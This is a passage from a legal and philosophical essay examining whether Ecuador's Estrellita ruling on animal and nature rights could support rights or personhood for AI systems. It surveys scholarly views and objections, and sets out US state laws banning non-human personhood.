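The ruling is just as hard to find in other people's arguments about AI. Gunkel, who teaches at Northern Illinois University, relies more on philosophy than on precedent. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) trace his approach to thinkers such as Emmanuel Levinas, who based ethics on the encounter with another person. Gunkel wants to include robots and AI in the category of the "other". Court rulings support this kind of argument as examples of the law recognizing new others, and he and Gellers used them that way on Twitter.

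In Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), Gunkel also says that robots' rights would probably be a very different set from human rights. The court's interspecies principle applies the same idea to animals. He does not draw on the ruling here, but an advocate could use Estrellita's case as a model for his point.

Some collections on the subject cover animals, nature and machines together. *Non-Human Rights* includes a chapter by Gunkel on robots and one by Edward Mussawir on a Colombian Constitutional Court case about a bear. It also includes Alain Pottage's "Why nature has no rights", so its contributors are not all arguing for extending rights.

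Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) take AI personhood seriously but give the nature precedents a much smaller role. Their paper, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argues that treating some advanced AI systems as objects could make the law incoherent. They separate persons the law creates, such as companies, from persons it recognises because of what they are, such as human beings, and they place rivers with the companies. In their view, the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains an object. Such a precedent might support company-like status for an AI system, but not rights based on what the system is. Their account fits a river with an official guardian body better than it fits Ecuador, where nature itself holds the rights.

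*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes from the history of emancipation that the law recognizes new groups when there is "undeniable moral evidence", which no AI system has yet provided. Gellers requires less, since he argues that social usefulness can also justify legal recognition.

### The argument reconstructed

None of these writers sets out a full argument from Estrellita's case to AI. Put together from the ruling and Gellers's work, it would run as follows:

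1. A subject of rights need not be human, as Ecuador's recognition of nature and of individual animals shows.
2. A subject of rights need not be a legal person, as Ecuador shows, or be able to owe duties in return, as Gellers argues from the glaciers case.
3. Rights need not copy human rights. They can be fitted to the holder, as in the interspecies principle.
4. Sentience is not a necessary condition, since the court also recognises rights in rivers and forests.
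5. Being natural is not a necessary condition either, because on Gellers's ethic no deep division separates natural things from made ones.
6. What should count instead is a combination of the entity's apparent properties, its relationships, its place in a wider social and ecological setting, and the practical benefits of recognising it.
7. Some AI systems have, or will have, enough of these to qualify.

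Therefore a legal system can recognise some AI systems as subjects of rights, with rights suited to them, and should not refuse merely because they are artificial.

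## Would the court's reasoning cover an AI system?

The reasoning of the Constitutional Court of Ecuador almost certainly would not cover an AI system. The court protected Estrellita as part of nature, and its account of nature does not obviously include software. But nobody had asked the judges about machines, and several of their general statements would help someone arguing that AI systems can hold rights.

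### Passages that favour AI rights

The court points out that "not all subjects of law are humans" (paragraph 81), and a footnote lists companies, foundations, trusts, peoples and nature as examples. The constitution also protects those who lack the civil capacity to exercise rights and take on obligations (paragraph 55), so a monkey or a river can have rights without owing duties. That reasoning would remove one of the main obstacles to legal rights for AI in the United States. New York judges refused to free the chimpanzee Tommy because he could not bear legal duties, and Ehrett (2026) applies the same argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank.

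Being lifeless does not rule out an AI system either, since the court counts water, air, land and light among the elements of nature (64). The interspecies principle requires animals' rights to depend on the kind of animal that holds them (98). If the same applied to AI, a system would not need a right to food or shelter, and a court could ask what that kind of system needs instead.

Advocates could also cite the court's short history of animal protection (76), but it gives little support for extending rights to machines. In this history, the law first protected animals as property, then for their welfare, then as parts of the environment, and finally as subjects of rights. The court calls this last phase unfinished (78), which might suggest that machines come next, but it bases the phase on recognising animals as "living beings with an intrinsic value" (77). It also recalls that Descartes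 thought animals were "simple machines" without pleasure or pain, and links his view to the period when the law treated them as things.

### Membership of nature

The favourable passages all concern rights holders that the constitution already recognises, or parts of them. Water and light qualify because they are a "fundamental basis" for life (64), which AI systems are not. Companies qualify because the law creates them, so an AI system could qualify in the same way only if legislators provided for it.

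An AI system would not qualify through sentience either. The court's strict definition requires a central nervous system as well as subjective responses to stimuli (86), so a future machine that had such responses through an electronic equivalent would still not meet it. The court attributes even sentience in the broad sense to "biotic elements" such as plants (85), so a program that merely reacts to its input would not have it. Rivers have rights without being sentient, but they qualify as nature, and an AI system would still need some basis of its own.

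The court's open list of rights (95 and 96) provides no basis for including an AI system, because it adds to the rights that nature and its elements hold without adding new holders. The court included animals on the separate ground that an individual organism is the basic unit of ecological organisation. In a footnote, it defines an organism as an entity capable of nutrition, reproduction and relating to its surroundings.

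Carmen Corral Ponce's dissent is no more helpful to the case for AI rights than the majority opinion, because she disagrees with the majority about how far nature's rights extend but agrees that they belong to nature.

### Does it matter that computers are made of natural materials?

An advocate might reply that AI is part of nature too. Its chips contain silicon and metals from the ground, and the people who build it are among nature's elements, according to a passage the court quotes in paragraph 65. Paragraph 66 describes nature as all the "beings, phenomena and biotic and abiotic elements" that coexist on Earth, which, read literally, would include a data centre.

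If everything people make from natural materials had the rights of nature, the cage in which the zoo kept Estrellita and the freezer that held her body would have them too, and a chainsaw would have the same standing as the forest. Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that could destroy ecosystems, which makes sense only if there is a difference between nature and what people do to it.

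The court's treatment of natural resources also suggests that its reasoning would not cover an AI system. People may use the elements of nature to live well if they choose the least harmful methods and the benefit justifies the damage (62). Computers are a product of such use. A river polluted by a mine could have a claim under this test against the people who extract metal for computer chips, but nothing in the test gives the chips a claim.

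Gellers would reject the division between natural and man-made things, but he would still need another test to separate an AI system from a freezer, perhaps the system's apparent intelligence or its relationships with people. The argument would then depend entirely on that test, so calling AI part of nature would add nothing.

### Wild animals and working animals

Suppose that a court let AI in anyway. The rights that it set out for wild animals would be hard to apply:

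| Right of a wild animal | Problem for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Not to become extinct because of human activity (111) | AI systems exist only because people build and run them. |
| Not to be captured, kept or traded (112) | A system has no earlier life in the wild. Someone has possessed it from the start. |
| To behave freely, without having to take on human characteristics (112 to 115) | Developers train chatbots to converse like people. Taken literally, this right would forbid making them. |
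| To restoration, preferably by returning to its natural ecosystem (174) | It has no ecosystem to return to. |

A domesticated animal is a closer match. The court accepts that people may use such animals for work and leisure (109 and 110), and people build AI for similar purposes. But this comparison would give an AI system little protection. Its owners could keep using it, subject to a ban on abusive or disproportionate treatment (175), and it is unclear what abuse would mean for something that may not be able to suffer.

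The comparison with domesticated animals is also circular, because it assumes that a program is part of nature. The court protects dogs and cows because they are animals descended from wild ones, and a program doesn't become part of nature by being useful in the way a cow is.

### Who would speak for an AI?

Estrellita's case shows how hard it can be to represent a rights-holder that cannot bring its own claim. Burbano wanted the monkey at home, but the environment ministry chose the zoo, and its representatives described wildlife as the "natural heritage of the state" (46). The court deferred to neither and told judges to protect a wild animal "objectively", treating its life, freedom and integrity as its own rights (173).

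That standard has some content for a monkey. According to the Harvard and Nonhuman Rights Project brief to the court, woolly monkeys live in large social groups and remember routes through the forest (11). A vet could examine Estrellita's teeth and weigh her. Judges might still be wrong about an animal's interests, but others can check their conclusions against what is known about the species.

An AI system has no comparable natural state. Its developer decides how it behaves and can change that later. One advantage it has over Estrellita is that it can answer questions about itself, and Ehrett notes that Claude and ChatGPT readily do so. But a company could train its system to say it was content, or miserable, so a court could treat such statements as evidence only if it could test them without relying on the company's word.

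It is also unclear whose interests the court would be protecting. Ehrett points out that a chatbot is an interface to an underlying model that runs across many data centres, and asks which of the two would be responsible for harm. The same question arises about rights. It is hard to say, for example, whether a company kills anything when it retires a model but keeps a copy in storage. A single conversation, a running copy and the stored model might each have a different claim to rights.

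Ehrett expects developers to become the representatives in practice, because a model cannot exist outside the hardware, and to gain political power from defending "helpless" systems. The Ecuadorian approach partly answers this concern. Article 71 lets anyone go to court for nature, and Burbano's years as Estrellita's keeper did not entitle her to decide what was best. An entity can also have rights while needing a representative. Hiebaum (2025) observes in *Legal Personhood for Nonhuman and Future Entities* that young children and companies have rights that others exercise for them. But open access to the courts only increases the number of people claiming to speak for an AI, without helping the judge choose between them.

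In a footnote to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the law professor Matthew Liebman describes a dilemma whose stakes grow with the number of AI systems. A programmer might one day create billions of sentient beings in moments, and it would be a moral atrocity if their lives consisted mainly of suffering. Yet giving them all political rights could let the companies or governments that control them sway elections.

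### A precedent or an example?

The Estrellita ruling is not a legal precedent for AI rights, even in Ecuador, for the reasons above. The court's power to set precedents that bind everyone comes from Ecuador's constitution (20) and applies only in Ecuador. Judges elsewhere may find the ruling persuasive, much as this court quoted Colombia's constitutional court, but they have no duty to follow it.

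A rights-holder's legal status in one country does not carry over to another. Liebman gives the example of Sandra, an orangutan in Buenos Aires whom an Argentine judge declared a non-human person. An appeal court set aside that part of the decision, and Sandra later moved to a sanctuary in Florida. The declaration would not have made her a legal person in Florida even if it had survived the appeal.

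The more modest claim, that the ruling shows legislators and courts can create non-human rights-holders, is true. Two Argentine academics, Silvina Pezzetta and Pablo Suárez, made a similar point in a brief to the Constitutional Court of Ecuador (14). They argued that "person" is a normative rather than a biological concept, and that those with the power to decide who counts as one do so somewhat arbitrarily.

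But the modest claim is of limited help to an advocate. Hiebaum distinguishes whether a non-human entity can be a legal person, whether a particular legal system treats it as one, and whether it should. He says that most of his analysis also applies to AI. The first question was settled long before Estrellita, because companies were legal persons. The court in her case answered a version of the second for animals in Ecuador. The third remains open for AI, and Hiebaum argues that even proof of moral status would not settle it, because moral status is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood.

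The court protected Estrellita for her own sake, whereas the law gives companies rights mainly because doing so is useful to people. An advocate who believes that AI systems could matter in themselves therefore has better reason to cite this ruling than to cite the rights of companies.

Even then, it would be hard for an AI system to gain protection the way Estrellita did, because a judge would have no text like Article 71 to interpret. Legislators would probably have to act first, and they have shown little sign of doing so. Alexander and colleagues find that the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has addressed the matter. Liebman mentions one apparent exception, Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. The government never released any supporting documents, and he thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

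### Objections to AI personhood

Critics on the left and right fear that AI personhood would mainly benefit technology companies. *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the rich have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability, and that technology investors now want to extend it to robots. The article also notes that many other causes have adopted personhood. In early 2026, a Māori politician proposed it for whales, a group of Indigenous tribes granted it to the Colorado River, and Puerto Rico's governor granted legal personality to zygotes.

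Ehrett, who previously worked for a Republican senator, reaches a similar conclusion about accountability. If an AI system's output counted as its developer's speech, the developer could invoke the constitutional right to free speech against regulation. Character.AI, a chatbot company, has already tried this defence in a lawsuit brought by the parents of a teenager who killed himself. The judge said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. If the system were itself a legal person, it would be hard to know how to punish it.

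These objections are strong against giving AI a status like a company's, but weaker against the kind of rights Estrellita had, because the law can separate protection from liability. Liebman describes the legal scholar Visa Kurki's theory that personhood is a bundle of separate elements. Infants, for example, have legal protection from harm but generally cannot be liable for causing it. A law could likewise forbid certain treatment of an AI system and leave its developer responsible for any damage. Corporate power would still be a worry, since developers could use the system's supposed interests to resist regulation.

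Ehrett also rejects the rights of nature as a model. He sees them as a way to make it harder to interfere with rivers and forests, and thinks calling this personhood is confusing because a river cannot act intentionally. Ecuador avoids that confusion because it does not require subjects of rights to be persons. But Ehrett's point suggests that an argument from rivers leaves out AI's apparent ability to act on its own, which is the feature that makes people wonder about AI.

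He also raises two social objections. Legal recognition could make relationships with chatbots more acceptable at a time when many people are already lonely. And if AI systems earned rights through their intelligence, people with intellectual disabilities could seem less valuable. The second objection applies only to arguments based on mental ability, which the Estrellita ruling did not rely on.

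In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel (2025) accepts a version of that danger, that AI rights could erode the status of human beings, but does not reject such rights. He traces the threat mainly to the common practice of basing entitlements on individual characteristics. He proposes basing them instead on the group to which an AI belongs, its "quasi species". He had proposed a similar solution for animals, and he limits this one to AI with a body, meaning intelligent robots.

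Ehrett uses much the same logic against AI. He quotes law professor Richard Cupp, who says human personhood comes from belonging to the human community, not from an assessment of each person's intellect. Both approaches protect a person with a severe disability, but they differ over whether any other group can qualify.

Fasel's proposal resembles the interspecies principle, but a robot's quasi species would have to determine both whether it has rights and which ones. In Ecuador, an animal has rights because it belongs to nature, and its species determines only which rights it has. Groups of robots are also harder to define than species. Biologists classify monkeys by ancestry and shared traits, but someone would have to decide whether to group robots by manufacturer, design or purpose. If a company could change a robot's group by changing its design, the company could also choose whether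 the robot had rights.

### American laws against non-human personhood

Some American states have ruled out the possibility in advance, starting with Idaho in 2022. Under Idaho's law, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" all "shall not be granted personhood". An earlier draft used the word "animals" alone, which could have included humans. The final version also protects the existing status of companies, municipalities and similar bodies.

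Representative Tammy Nichols introduced the bill less than a month after the Estrellita ruling, but she cited other examples: a tree in Georgia that supposedly owns itself, Sandra the orangutan, and a planned robot brothel in Houston whose robots, she said, were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman shows that Nichols misdescribed all three and reports finding no sign that anyone had proposed rights for the robots. Nichols acknowledged that nobody was seeking non-human personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". She also said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared personhood for farm animals.

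Utah followed in 2024 with a law under which government bodies, including courts and the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven categories of entity. AI is first on the list, which also includes bodies of water, land, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, accused environmentalists of using personhood "as a weapon". Campaigners who wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake opposed the bill.

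During the debate, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that Utah could give the lake rights without making it a person. This is close to what Ecuador did for nature. Idaho's law might allow this approach, since it bans "personhood" without defining the word. Utah's law is less likely to allow it because it defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another legal person. A lawyer could still argue that one or two protective rights do not meet that definition.

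Other states have taken narrower steps:

- Florida barred local governments in 2020 from granting legal rights to plants, animals or bodies of water. The law reserves the decision for the state and does not cover AI.
- A 2023 bill in North Dakota would have denied personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and even corporations. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing it.
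- Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in late 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and deny them "any form of legal personhood". They could not marry, own property or serve as company directors.

Ehrett supports the aim of the Ohio bill but thinks its definition of AI would cover almost all computing, "from calculators on up". He also thinks the ban on treating AI as conscious is counterproductive, because nobody needs a law to say that a hammer is not a person.

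Liebman thinks the Idaho and Utah laws show that personhood has no stable legal meaning and that legislators use it to express political values. Republicans in the two states voted 162 to 5 for the bills, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against. He finds it telling that the laws exclude rivers and animals but still count corporations as persons. A supporter could answer that a company, unlike a river, is a group of people who can be held to account. That distinction is reasonable, but Brooks gave a different one when he said that his bill identified personhood "as a human being".

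The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law in January 2025. A trial court dismissed the case that May, ruling that it was not a dispute the courts could decide. Both states' laws were in force in April 2026, and Ohio's bill was still pending. Whether any of this changed later in the year is unconfirmed.
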